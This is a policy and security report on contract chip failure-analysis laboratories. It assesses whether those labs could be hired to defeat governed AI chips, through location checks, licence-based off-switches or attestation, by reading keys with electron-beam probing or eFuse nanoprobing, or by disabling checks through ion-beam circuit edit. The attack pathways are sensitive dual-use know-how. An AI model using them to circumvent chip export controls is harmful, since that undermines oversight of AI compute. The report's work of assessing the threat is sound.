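# Contract failure-analysis laboratories for chips: who they are, how they screen customers, and whether they could be hired to attack governed chips

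## What failure-analysis laboratories do and why they matter for governed chips

Failure-analysis laboratories find out why a chip does not work by testing it electrically and physically opening it. Large chipmakers run their own laboratories, while contract laboratories are independent firms that work for paying customers. Their engineers can open a finished chip, photograph its wiring, measure a single transistor and reroute a connection. An attacker trying to copy a key out of a chip, or disable a control built into it, would need much the same skills. This now matters in practice for AI chips because legislators in Washington want a way to check where exported chips end up.

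A typical job begins when a company that designs chips gets back the first samples of a new product and one function does not work. Many designers own no factory. They send their layout to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the chips on silicon wafers. A packaging house then cuts up the wafers and seals each chip in a case with external contacts. The fault could have arisen at any of these stages, or from a supplier's material or machine, so the designer sends a few samples to a laboratory. Engineers there start with methods that leave the sample intact, such as X-rays and ultrasound. They then switch the chip on and look for a spot that glows faintly or runs hot. Once they know roughly where the fault is, they open the case and remove the chip's layers one at a time (delayering) until they can see it.

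If a wrong connection in the layout caused the failure, the laboratory can patch a few spare samples by circuit edit. An engineer cuts one wire and lays down another using a focused ion beam, an instrument that cuts and deposits material with a fine beam of ions. The designer continues testing with the patched samples and confirms that the correction works before paying the foundry for new wafers.

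WinTech Nano (胜科纳米), a laboratory company based in Suzhou and listed in Shanghai, offers every step of that job. Its annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), divides the business into three lines. Failure analysis looks for the cause of a fault. Materials analysis determines the composition and structure of a sample, including traces of contamination. Reliability analysis tests how well chips withstand heat, humidity, static discharge and long hours of operation.

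Misuse could be hard to tell apart from a laboratory's legitimate work. WinTech Nano sells circuit edit as one of its physical tests, alongside electron microscopy, so asking for it is an ordinary request. Its failure analysis also includes taking chips apart to find weaknesses that have not yet caused trouble, so sending in a working chip is no cause for suspicion either.

### Why chip firms buy the work in

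WinTech Nano promotes the term "Labless" for outsourcing this work, which echoes "fabless", the industry's term for a chip designer without a factory. The company applies it to firms with no laboratory and to firms that keep a small one but send most of the work out.

WinTech Nano argues that few firms can afford a full set of the best instruments. A firm needs them mainly when a product is in development or a production line is starting up, and they sit idle in between, whereas a laboratory with many customers can keep them busy. Skilled staff are also scarce, and an in-house team tends to know only its employer's part of the supply chain. WinTech Nano gives the example of a packaging company's engineers, who may fail to recognise a defect that arose in wafer manufacture. It also argues that outside laboratories are neutral, so their findings carry more weight when a designer, a foundry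 and a packaging house each have reason to blame one another.

WinTech Nano's business depends on this argument, and the company is making it to investors, but events in Taiwan support it. In January the Taipei Times (2026) reported record 2025 revenue at two laboratory companies there, MA-tek and MSSCORPS, both of which credited AI chips. MA-tek pointed to cloud companies such as Google and Meta, which now design their own processors, release a new generation every year or two, and have less time to get each one right. MSSCORPS counts Nvidia among its customers, along with Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make the equipment that foundries use. Even the richest chip designers, then, outsource some of this work, and AI chips already pass through contract laboratories. However, the designers who send those chips can supply the layout, which an attacker normally wouldn't have.

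Confidentiality is central to the trade, and WinTech Nano indicates in an investor document that customers do much of the checking. It says leading chip firms examine a laboratory's qualifications, quality and technical level before hiring it, and then tend to stay with it. The company uses a basic information sheet to follow its own customers' needs and sets credit terms based on their finances and reputation. It sends some tests to other laboratories when its machines are full or a job is outside its range. It mentions no other checks on customers, but an investor document is an unlikely place to describe security procedures, so this is only weak evidence that none exist.

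### Governed chips

A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in mechanism that reports on, limits or licenses its use. Researchers usually call such a mechanism "hardware-enabled". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to mechanisms in network cards and switches as well as in the AI processor. It also notes that a mechanism may not need new circuitry if a firmware update can build on the chip's existing security features.

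One proposal is offline licensing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a chip that needs an active licence to operate and uses the licence up as it computes. When the licence is used up, the chip slows down or stops.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes the same idea further by proposing an off-switch made of thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across each processor. Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorising body. That body signs the number with a private key and sends the result back as a licence. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, and each operation then lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the small piece of essential work it controls,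 such as routing data, and the whole computation goes wrong. Petrie chose a switch that needs constant renewal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place. He estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor.

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. In attested reporting, the chip produces verifiable statements about its own use, such as how much computation a training run consumed or how many processors took part. O'Gara and colleagues want an outside auditor to be able to trust such statements without seeing the model.

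### What exists and what the law may require

According to CNAS, processors on sale today from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features that policies for governing chips would need. Some firms use these features to ensure that a chip loads only approved software, or to check remotely that nobody has compromised it. Some offer operating licences that let them deactivate certain functions remotely.

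Chip tracking also exists, in systems that serve the chips' owners. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centre sites, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips to guard against theft, a claim that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* attributes to two sources. A governed chip's mechanism has to hold up against an owner who wants it to fail, which is much harder.

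The location check is the new mechanism closest to use. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both cite demonstrations on H100s, though both are campaigning for a mandate. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do such checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and notes that the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, publicly called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

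*Tracking AI Chips*, a more detached assessment published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favours a centralised system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET's researchers expect such a system to help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but they also find significant shortcomings that they think have had too little attention. Licences that govern a whole AI processor are still proposals, as is Petrie's off-switch. Petrie notes that the leading designers would have to build his blocks into their chips, that new hardware takes years, and that replacing older chips takes even longer.

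The most relevant bill is the Chip Security Act. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning legislation to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up. The bill that eight House members introduced that May centred on verifying location (Reuters, 2025). A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Software, firmware, hardware and physical measures all qualify, as do periodic on-site audits. An exporter might therefore comply through inspections alone, with nothing inside the chip for an attacker to defeat. The quoted requirement is also only to verify whether somebody has diverted a chip, not to shut the chip down.

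The bill would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on the move to add three export-control measures to it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that this was the last approval the package needed and, citing Bloomberg, that the text was expected within days. Passage was still uncertain. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures no more than a 65% chance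 of passing.

Another bill in the package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Such a ban would probably make smuggled chips more valuable, which would also make it more valuable to defeat any controls built into them.

### Reading a secret and changing a circuit

CNAS warns that firms do not typically design commercial mechanisms of this kind to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. An invasive attack opens the chip's package and works on the silicon itself. The attacker may want to read a secret, such as a cryptographic key, or to change a circuit so that a check never happens or always succeeds. Reading a secret uses the laboratory's fault-finding service, in which engineers expose, image and measure the inside of a chip, while changing a circuit uses circuit edit.

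An attacker who extracts a secret from one chip has a string of digits that can be used against every chip that shares it, so it hardly matters if the extraction destroys the sample. Changing a circuit affects only the chip being modified, and that chip must still work afterwards. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. At that scale, an attack that must be repeated on every chip is a much smaller threat than the extraction of a shared secret.

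Designers can partly choose which of these problems an attacker faces. In Petrie's main design, the chip only checks signatures, using the authorising body's public key, which anybody may know. The chip holds no secret worth reading, so an attacker in a laboratory would have to alter thousands of separate blocks on each chip. Petrie also sketches supplementary blocks that do store secrets, and advises making every secret different so that reading one does not unlock many.

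Location checks and attested reports instead require the chip to prove its identity to somebody else, which ordinarily takes a private key inside the chip. Anyone who reads that key may be able to make another machine impersonate the chip. If every chip has its own key, the attacker has to start again with each one. Still, reading a secret would be useful for attacking the mechanism closest to deployment, and Petrie's solution of leaving no secret on the chip cannot readily be applied there.

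Besides invasive work, Petrie's list of attacks includes design flaws, reused licences, faults induced by voltage or laser, and theft of the authorising body's keys. Several of these need no laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open problem. A state may have its own laboratories, but for most other attackers a contract laboratory would be the obvious place to find the instruments and staff. How many such laboratories can work on a chip as advanced as a current AI processor, and how many of those are in mainland China? What do they check about a customer's identity, authority to have the sample analysed, and purpose? Could somebody hire one, openly or under a pretext, to attack a governed chip?

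## What the laboratories can do, from service catalogues and instrument papers

A laboratory that offers to work on a 3 nm chip may mean that it can photograph the inside of the chip, measure a single transistor, or rewire the chip and return it in working order. Photography is the easiest because engineers can destroy the rest of the chip to get the picture. Measuring a transistor requires keeping it and its contacts intact, though the rest of the chip doesn't have to work. Rewiring a chip requires leaving everything working except the connection they are changing. All three tasks are difficult on AI processors. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips on variants of its 5 nm process, and newer designs use 3 nm.

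Catalogues often leave it unclear which kind of work a stated node applies to, or name no node. EAG Laboratories' *Speed up your product development cycle with quick and easy FIB edits* (2017), a flyer from a large American laboratory company, offers circuit edit at "leading edge technology nodes" but gives no number. Most other published figures also come from companies with something to sell, including Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes many of the instruments. These companies publish their successes, so their figures indicate what a good team has managed at least once, and an ordinary job may go worse.

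### Opening and thinning the chip

An AI processor usually sits face down in its package, with its wiring underneath and the bare back of the silicon facing a metal lid. Removing the lid exposes the back. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so engineers can see the transistors from behind after thinning and polishing the silicon.

Thinning is delicate because large packages bend. Kang's workshop slides, *Intro to Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Chip Circuit Edit*, show a packaged chip that bowed by more than 100 micrometres after its lid was removed. The job was meant to leave as little as 10 micrometres of silicon, so a flat cut would have gone through the chip in some places. Kang's solution is to map the remaining thickness and correct the milling path before each new round.

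EAG Laboratories' *Precision Meets Innovation* (2024) describes a commercial service of this kind. The service uses a computer-controlled five-axis mill that measures the sample with light as it cuts, corrects for warping and is accurate to about a micrometre. One photograph shows the main, central die (a single piece of silicon) of an AI processor after thinning and polishing. So at least one contract laboratory already performs the first step on AI processors.

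A thinned chip normally still works, and the next step requires a running chip. But it has lost part of its cooling. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so running a thinned one at full speed again would require fitting a new lid or heat sink to very thin silicon. EAG Laboratories does not give a time per chip or a breakage rate.

### Finding the right spot

To locate a fault, engineers connect the chip to a tester that runs it through a fixed sequence of inputs. WinTech Nano offers to look for heat and faint light from the chip, and to scan it point by point with an infrared laser while an engineer watches for a change in its electrical behaviour.

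Another optical method reads signals directly, using a laser aimed through the back of the silicon. The light that a working transistor reflects varies slightly with the voltage on it, so the reflection can show when the transistor switches. Optical methods generally leave the chip working, but modern transistors are too small for them to isolate easily. In *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a 2024 white paper from Thermo Fisher, Kirby and Gu write that optical methods narrow a fault down to hundreds of nanometres. On a 5 nm chip, an area that size contains many transistors.

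Kirby and Gu call electron-beam probing necessary for this reason. A surface struck by electrons emits more or fewer electrons depending on its voltage, so live wires appear brighter or darker in the image. The chip sits in a vacuum chamber, powered and connected to an outside tester. The resolution is about ten times better than with light, enough to narrow the search to a few transistors. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Advanced logic characterization techniques* makes the same claim for nodes below 5 nm, where the company's instrument can probe through layers of metal wiring.

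This service comes closest of any in the catalogue to reading a secret from a running chip. Kirby and Gu cite a 2021 conference paper on using an electron beam to read logic and memory. A failure-analysis engineer normally has a test program that makes the chip repeat one operation, and knows what the correct signal looks like, but an outsider may have neither the program nor that knowledge.

### Delayering and nanoprobing

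Laboratories used to delayer chips with chemicals and polishing pads. EAG Laboratories' *Advancing Semiconductor Failure Analysis* (2024) rejects those methods for the newest chips because their layers are too thin and intricate. The company instead wears the surface away with xenon ions from a plasma focused ion beam and photographs each layer as it appears. It can expose an area of up to 200 by 200 micrometres this way, and engineers can expose several such areas on one chip.

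Engineers removing a chip's layers also need to know when to stop. Kirby and Gu show one method on a 5 nm device, working from its tenth metal layer down to the contacts just above the transistors. The ion beam drives a small electric current through the sample, and the current rises and falls as the beam passes from one layer to the next. An engineer can watch a graph of the current and stop at the chosen layer.

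The main die of the H100, an AI processor, measures about 814 square millimetres, roughly 20,000 times the area of a 200-micrometre window. Such a small window doesn't hinder an engineer who already knows where the fault is, but it would hinder somebody searching for an unknown circuit.

Specialists can expose much larger areas. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) describe removing the layers of an entire chip from the back with a chemically assisted ion beam. They work for Varioscale, a Californian company, and L3Harris, an American defence contractor. They say they do this to extract a chip's internal structure and check it against the intended design. Full-chip delayering therefore works on 10 nm chips, two generations behind the process used for the H100.

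Delayering ruins the chip, but the transistors beneath can survive, and engineers can then measure them by nanoprobing. According to 埃爾思科技's *先進半導體製程檢測之關鍵耗材「奈米探針」國產化製備技術研發計畫*, a project summary from a Taiwanese needle maker, the contacts on chips below 45 nm are less than 150 nanometres apart. The operator therefore has to find them with an electron microscope or an atomic-force microscope, which feels the surface with a fine tip, and touch them with tungsten needles whose points have a radius of less than 40 nanometres.

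Nanoprobing measures the electrical behaviour of one transistor or one wire. EAG Laboratories' *EAG's Nanoprobing Capabilities* (2024) advertises eight needles, structures smaller than 10 nanometres, voltages up to 100 volts in either direction and temperatures from −20 to 150°C. The 10-nanometre figure is a physical size, not a process node. Node names stopped matching real dimensions long ago, and many parts of a 5 nm chip are larger than 10 nanometres. The company calls the technique non-destructive, which is true of the measurement but not of the delayering that comes before it. Samples can be up to 20 by 20 millimetres, so somebody would have to cut a piece out of an H100 die to make it fit.

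EAG Laboratories also lists memory cells and eFuses among the things it can probe. An eFuse is a microscopic link that a chip can permanently alter to store one bit, and designers use rows of them for serial numbers, settings and sometimes cryptographic keys. A chipmaker would ordinarily examine an eFuse to check whether it blew properly. Someone trying to recover a key would want a similar measurement, repeated across perhaps 128 or 256 bits. The company doesn't state the process node for its eFuse work or how quickly its engineers can probe eFuses.

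Thermo Fisher's evidence for probing at a particular node is stronger. Kirby and Gu show needles on a 5 nm device and cite a 2022 conference paper on the full delayering and probing sequence. They add that probing the most advanced nodes requires a dedicated instrument that is stable enough to land needles on the contacts, and delayering that does not alter the transistors underneath.

### Electron microscopy

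Most jobs end with an image of the defect from a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a slice of the chip. An ion beam cuts the slice, a few tens of nanometres thick, from the exact place that the earlier steps identified. The image shows the arrangement of atoms, and a further measurement identifies the elements present. Kirby and Gu expect a modern microscope to handle five to ten samples an hour. That figure excludes finding the defect and cutting the slice, although they describe cutting as routine even below 5 nm.

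Shrinking chip features affect microscopy less than the laboratories' other services, because the instruments can already resolve atoms and the sample doesn't have to work afterwards. The equipment is also spreading. CIQTEK, a Chinese instrument maker, reports that its DB550 cut clean slices from real 5 nm chips with the transistors' fins intact. This supports the claim that the DB550 can be used to image 5 nm chips, but it isn't evidence that the instrument could edit them.

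### Circuit edit

Circuit edit uses a beam of gallium ions, and gases fed in beside it either speed up the cutting or deposit new material. EAG Laboratories' *FIB Circuit Edit & Debug* lists tungsten and platinum for new wires and silicon dioxide for insulation. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a tutorial at the ISTFA failure-analysis conference, adds that operators can remove transistors, change how they behave, or build simple resistors and capacitors. They can do this on finished modules that go back into a system. One plan in Kang's slides is to disconnect the input of a latch, a circuit that stores one bit, and connect it to the power supply.

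Beam resolution is the least informative of the published precision figures, because the holes the equipment can make are much wider. EAG Laboratories gives a beam resolution of 4 to 5 nanometres and an accuracy of about 20 nanometres. But the company's *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) reports that the smallest possible hole was 100 nanometres across, with a depth of up to 20 times its width, or about 2 micrometres. The finest wires on a 7 nm chip repeat roughly every 40 nanometres, so a hole that wide would also hit the wires next to the target. The company found that even most 20 nm and 28 nm designs required special techniques because a direct hole would not work.

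The same application note nevertheless reports successful edits at 7 nm for customers who were still developing their products. It reports that many experts thought the technique unworkable below 20 nm, but claims it can work at any node, provided the operator can find an area with suitable shapes and clearances.

The wire a customer wants to change may have no free space near it, which can make it hard to edit with a focused ion beam. *Repair Friendly Layout Generation for FIB Technology* (Chen and Chao, 2013) describes a design-stage method that makes small changes to finished wiring so that the beam can repair a larger share of it, without slowing the circuit's longest path. An ordinary layout evidently leaves some connections out of reach. A designer who wanted to protect a control could presumably bury its wires under dense ones.

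EAG Laboratories says an edit takes hours, compared with six to eight weeks for new wafers. Once an edit has worked on a prototype, the company offers to repeat it on hundreds more chips. It doesn't say which process node those batches use, and they may well be simpler jobs than the 7 nm ones. Still, the offer means that an edit has to be researched only once, and each further chip then takes only machine time. Repeated edits would be a much greater threat to a control that sits in one place than to Petrie's scattered off-switch. One instrument would need more than a year per chip to alter the off-switch's 10,000 blocks, even at an optimistic one hour per block.

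None of these companies publishes a success rate. Eurofins FQL's *LSI circuit correction*, from a Japanese laboratory, promises "a high processing yield" without giving a figure. Edits can fail because copper wears away unevenly under the beam, and an operator who digs slightly too deep can cause a short circuit or cut the wrong wire. EAG Laboratories attributes much of the outcome to the operator's experience, since the instruments are not fully automatic. Empa's *Checklist for Chip Modifications by FIB*, an order form from a Swiss federal laboratory, requires every customer to send at least one dummy sample.

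### What newer chips change

The channel, the path that current takes through a transistor, used to lie flat in the silicon. During the 2010s manufacturers raised it into a thin vertical fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. At 2 nm TSMC has moved to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds a stack of thin sheets. Kirby and Gu report that narrower manufacturing tolerances bring more subtle defects, such as a circuit that is slightly too slow. These defects are harder to locate, and engineers have had to adapt their methods to measure the new transistors. One recent technique involves cutting out a sliver of silicon, mounting it on a microscope grid and probing a single channel inside one gate-all-around transistor.

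In circuit edit, the ion beam is more likely to damage smaller, more fragile transistors. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells one instrument for chips of 14 nm and above and another, the Centrios HX, for those below 7 nm. It advertises the HX's low landing energy, which means the ions are slower and do not penetrate as far into the chip. It also lists a sharper image resolution for the HX, 2.5 nm against 3.5 nm for the standard model.

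Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip may be a bigger obstacle. Until recently, chips carried both power and signal wires on the front, which left the back free for lasers and ion beams. TSMC's A16 process puts the power wires on the back. 황 (2026) reported in August, in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, that TSMC was expected to start volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that the process suits AI accelerators.

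The metal on the back blocks laser light, so Kirby and Gu consider the transistors effectively out of reach from that side unless an ion beam first cuts through the metal. That means cutting into the power supply of a circuit that the engineer wants to watch running. Electron beams can get through metal wiring from either side, but engineers still have to delayer the chip very precisely first.

Attackers would face the same difficulty, and the timing could favour defenders. Petrie expects new security hardware to take years to reach AI chips, by which time processes like A16 may be common. However, TSMC and its customers also have to debug these chips, so there is a market for instruments that can do it. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) argues that denser chips and more complex packages make a faulty first version more likely and circuit edit more valuable. Akerson works for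 Thermo Fisher Scientific, so he has an interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound. The company already promotes the Centrios HX for gate-all-around chips with buried power rails, a related design in which the supply wires run beneath the transistors.

A package can also block access to a die by stacking other silicon on top of it. In an H100, the memory sits beside the processor, so the back of the processor is accessible. AMD's MI300 processors instead stack computing dies on top of other dies. To reach a lower die from above, an engineer would have to remove the die covering it, and the processor would stop working. EAG Laboratories lists stacked packages among the samples it can mill, but cutting into a stack is much easier than keeping all of it working. Stacking could therefore protect a control on a lower die from circuit edit, but it would do much less to stop someone willing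 to destroy the chip to read it.

### What each firm claims, node by node

WinTech Nano writes that its coverage of advanced processes reaches 3 nm, but it makes this claim about its analysis in general. The same document lists circuit edit and transistor-level measurement without giving nodes for them, so the claim could be true even if the company can only do imaging at 3 nm. The company also concedes that China's chip-testing industry still lags behind those of developed countries.

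The evidence on Taiwan's MA-tek also leaves unclear whether it can edit circuits on the most advanced chips. In 2021 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported rising demand from TSMC for MA-tek's and MSSCORPS's work on chips below 7 nm. DIGITIMES's *閎康5月營收創高 AI衝上2奈米、A16催生半導體檢測需求* (2026) links MA-tek's recent growth to the 2 nm and A16 process nodes, and attributes it mainly to materials analysis and failure analysis. The trade directory eTesters lists focused-ion-beam circuit editing as a separate MA-tek service but doesn't specify the nodes it covers.

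iST, MA-tek's Taiwanese rival, gives circuit edit a prominent place. It comes first among the services in 宜特科技's *114年度徵才活動* (2025), a recruitment sheet, and iST mentions circuit debugging and a platform for AI chips in its profile for a 2026 trade fair. A related Shanghai company offers chip circuit modification in SEMI's *苏试宜特(上海)检测技术股份有限公司*, an industry association's member page. None of these entries names a node either.

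| Firm | Imaging or general analysis | Nanoprobing | Circuit edit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAG Laboratories | "Leading-edge" chips, no node | Structures below 10 nanometres | 28, 20 and 14 nm on its service page; 7 nm reported in 2020 | EAG Laboratories, EAG Laboratories, EAG Laboratories, EAG Laboratories |
| WinTech Nano | 3 nm | Offered, no node | Offered, no node | WinTech Nano |
| MA-tek | Demand linked to 2 nm and A16 | Not stated | Offered, no node | DIGITIMES, eTesters |
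| iST | Offered, no node | Not stated | Offered, no node | 宜特科技 |
| Sushi iST (苏试宜特), Shanghai | Offered, no node | Not stated | Offered, no node | SEMI |
| Eurofins FQL | Not stated | Not stated | 28 nm to 2 micrometres | Eurofins FQL |
| Thermo Fisher (instruments) | 5 nm | 5 nm | Below 7 nm | Kirby and Gu, Thermo Fisher Scientific |

EAG Laboratories is the only laboratory in the table with a published edit below 14 nm. Its own service page still presents 28, 20 and 14 nm as advanced, so edits at 7 nm may be exceptional jobs. The blanks for MA-tek and iST are only weak evidence of a limit on what they can do, because directory entries and recruitment sheets are short and a laboratory can discuss a difficult edit privately with a customer such as a chip designer. Thermo Fisher's figures show that an instrument for newer chips is on sale, but not who has bought one or how well they use it.

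Waiting times are equally hard to establish. MA-tek's sales set a record for the third month in a row in May 2026, according to DIGITIMES, so its instruments are probably busy. A new customer with an unusual request could wait a long time, or could pay for faster service.

### The role of layout files

Customers normally supply the design's layout file, often called a GDS file after its format, which records the shape and position of everything on every layer. A circuit-edit operator can see only the surface of the chip and uses the file, which EAG Laboratories compares to a road map, to find buried wires. The instrument's software overlays the layout on an image of the surface, the operator aligns the two using visible landmarks, and the stage then moves to the buried wire.

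Besides the file, Empa requires customers to state how many metal layers the chip has, which entry in the file corresponds to each layer, and the coordinates of every cut and connection, with detailed screenshots. The file must include fillers, which are small, unconnected pieces of metal among the wires. Empa will not modify the chip if the customer does not know whether the metal is aluminium or copper.

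Some chip edits are much easier than altering one fine wire deep inside an AI processor. In March 2026 China's Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) specified ten new contact pads on each of three of its chips, 50 micrometres square and connected to the top layer of metal (*HYLITE100F FIB 说明*, 2026). The instructions are mostly layout pictures that zoom in on each site and mark it with yellow boxes. The pads are 500 times as wide as the smallest hole in EAG Laboratories' 2020 note, and the top layer is the easiest to reach.

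Somebody without the layout file would have to reconstruct at least part of it by delayering other copies of the chip and photographing each layer. DiBattista and Chivas's team has shown that a whole 10 nm chip can be delayered and photographed. Somebody would then have to turn the photographs into a circuit diagram and work out which of billions of transistors carry out the check. No laboratory in the table publishes a price, a duration or a success rate for an edit that starts without a layout.

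Imaging and nanoprobing depend less on the layout file. An engineer can photograph or measure whatever lies in the window, although it may be hard to tell what the structure does without a layout. A missing file is therefore a greater obstacle to changing a governed chip than to taking one apart. Lacking the file may also make a customer conspicuous, since the people who have a processor's layout mostly work for its designer or foundry. However, Empa's checklist has only technical questions about the layout and none about who owns the design.

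## Which firms exist and how many work in mainland China, from filings and registers

At least three companies sell chip failure analysis from laboratories in mainland China, and the real number is probably several dozen. Far fewer offer the services most useful for attacking a governed chip. WinTech Nano is the only company confirmed to offer both delayering and nanoprobing there. None is confirmed to be able to edit circuits at 7 nm or below, although a few probably can.

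This evidence comes from company filings, press reports and trade directories. Filings are the most reliable, since directors are legally liable for their accuracy. But companies write them for investors, who care more about revenue and growth than about technical capabilities, such as which chips a lab can edit with an ion beam.

### The Taiwanese firms

MA-tek had revenue of NT$5.55 billion (about US$176 million) in 2025, 8.5% more than the year before. *Ma-tek August revenue hits record, eyes U.S. FA, MA service in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports sales of NT$4.196 billion for the first eight months of 2026, up 17.66%. If sales stay at August's level, revenue for 2026 will be about NT$6.5 billion.

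MA-tek provides laboratory services in Taiwan, China, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia, according to the stock-data site StoxRay. Mainland China's share of the business is less clear. The Taipei Times wrote in 2025 that "Taiwan and China accounted for 45 percent of revenue last year," which could mean 45% together or 45% each.

The article almost certainly means that Taiwan and China each contributed 45% of MA-tek's 2024 revenue, since it puts Japan at 10% and the three shares then add up to 100%. If Taiwan and China had contributed only 45% between them, another 45% would have had to come from Singapore, Malaysia and customers further away, which is hard to believe of a company that works for TSMC. TradingView, which compiles company accounts, also attributes NT$2.25 billion of MA-tek's NT$4.81 billion revenue to China, or 47%, in what is evidently 2023. Its figures for the year before give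 45%.

On this reading, MA-tek earned about NT$2.3 billion from mainland China in 2024, or a little over RMB 500 million. WinTech Nano's revenue from all countries that year was RMB 415 million. MA-tek, a Taiwanese company, may therefore have the largest contract laboratory business in mainland China. The comparison is rough because MA-tek's figure covers all its services and may include samples that mainland customers sent to Taiwan.

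Craft, a company directory, lists MA-tek addresses in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Suzhou and Xiamen but does not show which are laboratories. The Suzhou address is a single room on a tenth floor. It is probably a sales office, since electron microscopes are heavy and sensitive to vibration. The Shenzhen and Xiamen addresses are on the ground floor and seem more likely to be laboratories.

MSSCORPS had revenue of NT$2.18 billion in 2025, less than half of MA-tek's. Its clients also include Apple and TSMC. The Taipei Times reports that its laboratories in China, the United States and Japan together brought in about 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If that quarter was typical, the three countries together contributed roughly NT$460 million over the year, so the mainland business must be much smaller than MA-tek's.

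It is also unclear when that business started. In 2025 the chairman, Gino Leou, told reporters that overseas markets including China would start generating revenue later that year. But overseas laboratories had already brought in 17.4% of revenue in the third quarter of 2024, according to the company's figures. Leou may have meant only newly opened sites.

iST's former mainland business appears to have changed hands. The Shanghai company in SEMI's member directory is called 苏试宜特 (Sushi iST), which combines iST's Chinese name with that of Sushi, a testing group from Suzhou. The name suggests that Sushi took the company over, but doesn't show whether iST kept a stake or still shares staff and methods with it. Either way, the laboratory still operates in Shanghai and still offers circuit edit.

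### WinTech Nano and EAG Laboratories

WinTech Nano began in Singapore, where its founder opened a commercial laboratory in 2004. The Suzhou company was set up in 2012, bought the Singapore laboratory in 2017 and listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in March 2025. Its chairman, Li Xiaomin, controls 53.75% of the shares, according to WinTech Nano's plan for selling new shares, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案* (2026).

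WinTech Nano has laboratories in Suzhou, Nanjing, Fujian, Shenzhen, Qingdao, Beijing and Singapore. Its 2025 revenue rose 27.5% to RMB 529.5 million (about US$74 million), but net profit fell 24% to RMB 61.9 million. The company reports that mainland customers brought in 88% of revenue from its main business, and that almost all of that came from failure analysis and materials analysis.

WinTech Nano has served more than 2,000 customers since it began, including the American firms Applied Materials, Qualcomm and Broadcom. It names these three in *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集资金使用可行性分析报告* (2026), a feasibility report on its expansion, to support its case for a larger Singapore laboratory, so that laboratory probably handles much of their work. The company has also won work near Qingdao from Goertek, a Chinese electronics manufacturer.

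EAG Laboratories, which reported the 7 nm edit, belongs to Eurofins Scientific, a testing group based in Luxembourg.

| Firm | Owner | Latest annual revenue | Laboratories | Named customers | Mainland presence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-tek | Public company, Taiwan | NT$5.55 billion (2025) | Taiwan, mainland China, Japan; also serves Singapore and Malaysia | TSMC, Rapidus | Addresses in four cities; about 45% of 2024 revenue | Taipei Times, Taipei Times, Craft, StoxRay |
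| MSSCORPS | Public company, Taiwan | NT$2.18 billion (2025) | Taiwan, mainland China, United States, Japan | TSMC, Nvidia, Apple, Applied Materials, Lam Research | At least one laboratory | Taipei Times, Taipei Times |
| iST | Public company, Taiwan | – | Taiwan | – | Former business now called Sushi iST | SEMI |
| Eurofins EAG | Eurofins Scientific | – | United States, Europe | – | – | – |
| WinTech Nano | Li Xiaomin controls 53.75% | RMB 529.5 million (2025) | Six mainland locations, Singapore | Applied Materials, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Goertek | Headquarters and most laboratories | WinTech Nano, WinTech Nano, WinTech Nano |

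A dash means the sources used here give no figure or name. The firm may still have revenue, customers or a mainland laboratory.

### Counting the mainland laboratories

The count below includes each firm once if it has a laboratory in mainland China and sells its services to outside customers. Counting sites would exaggerate the number of independent businesses, because laboratories open branches near customers who want quick results. WinTech Nano alone has six mainland locations, all under one management system.

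The count has three tiers:

- **Any chip failure analysis.** This includes firms that only test chips electrically, take X-rays or open packages.
- **Delayering and nanoprobing.** A firm must offer both to qualify.
- **Circuit edit at 7 nm or below.** This covers the processes that TSMC uses for current AI processors, plus the generation before them.

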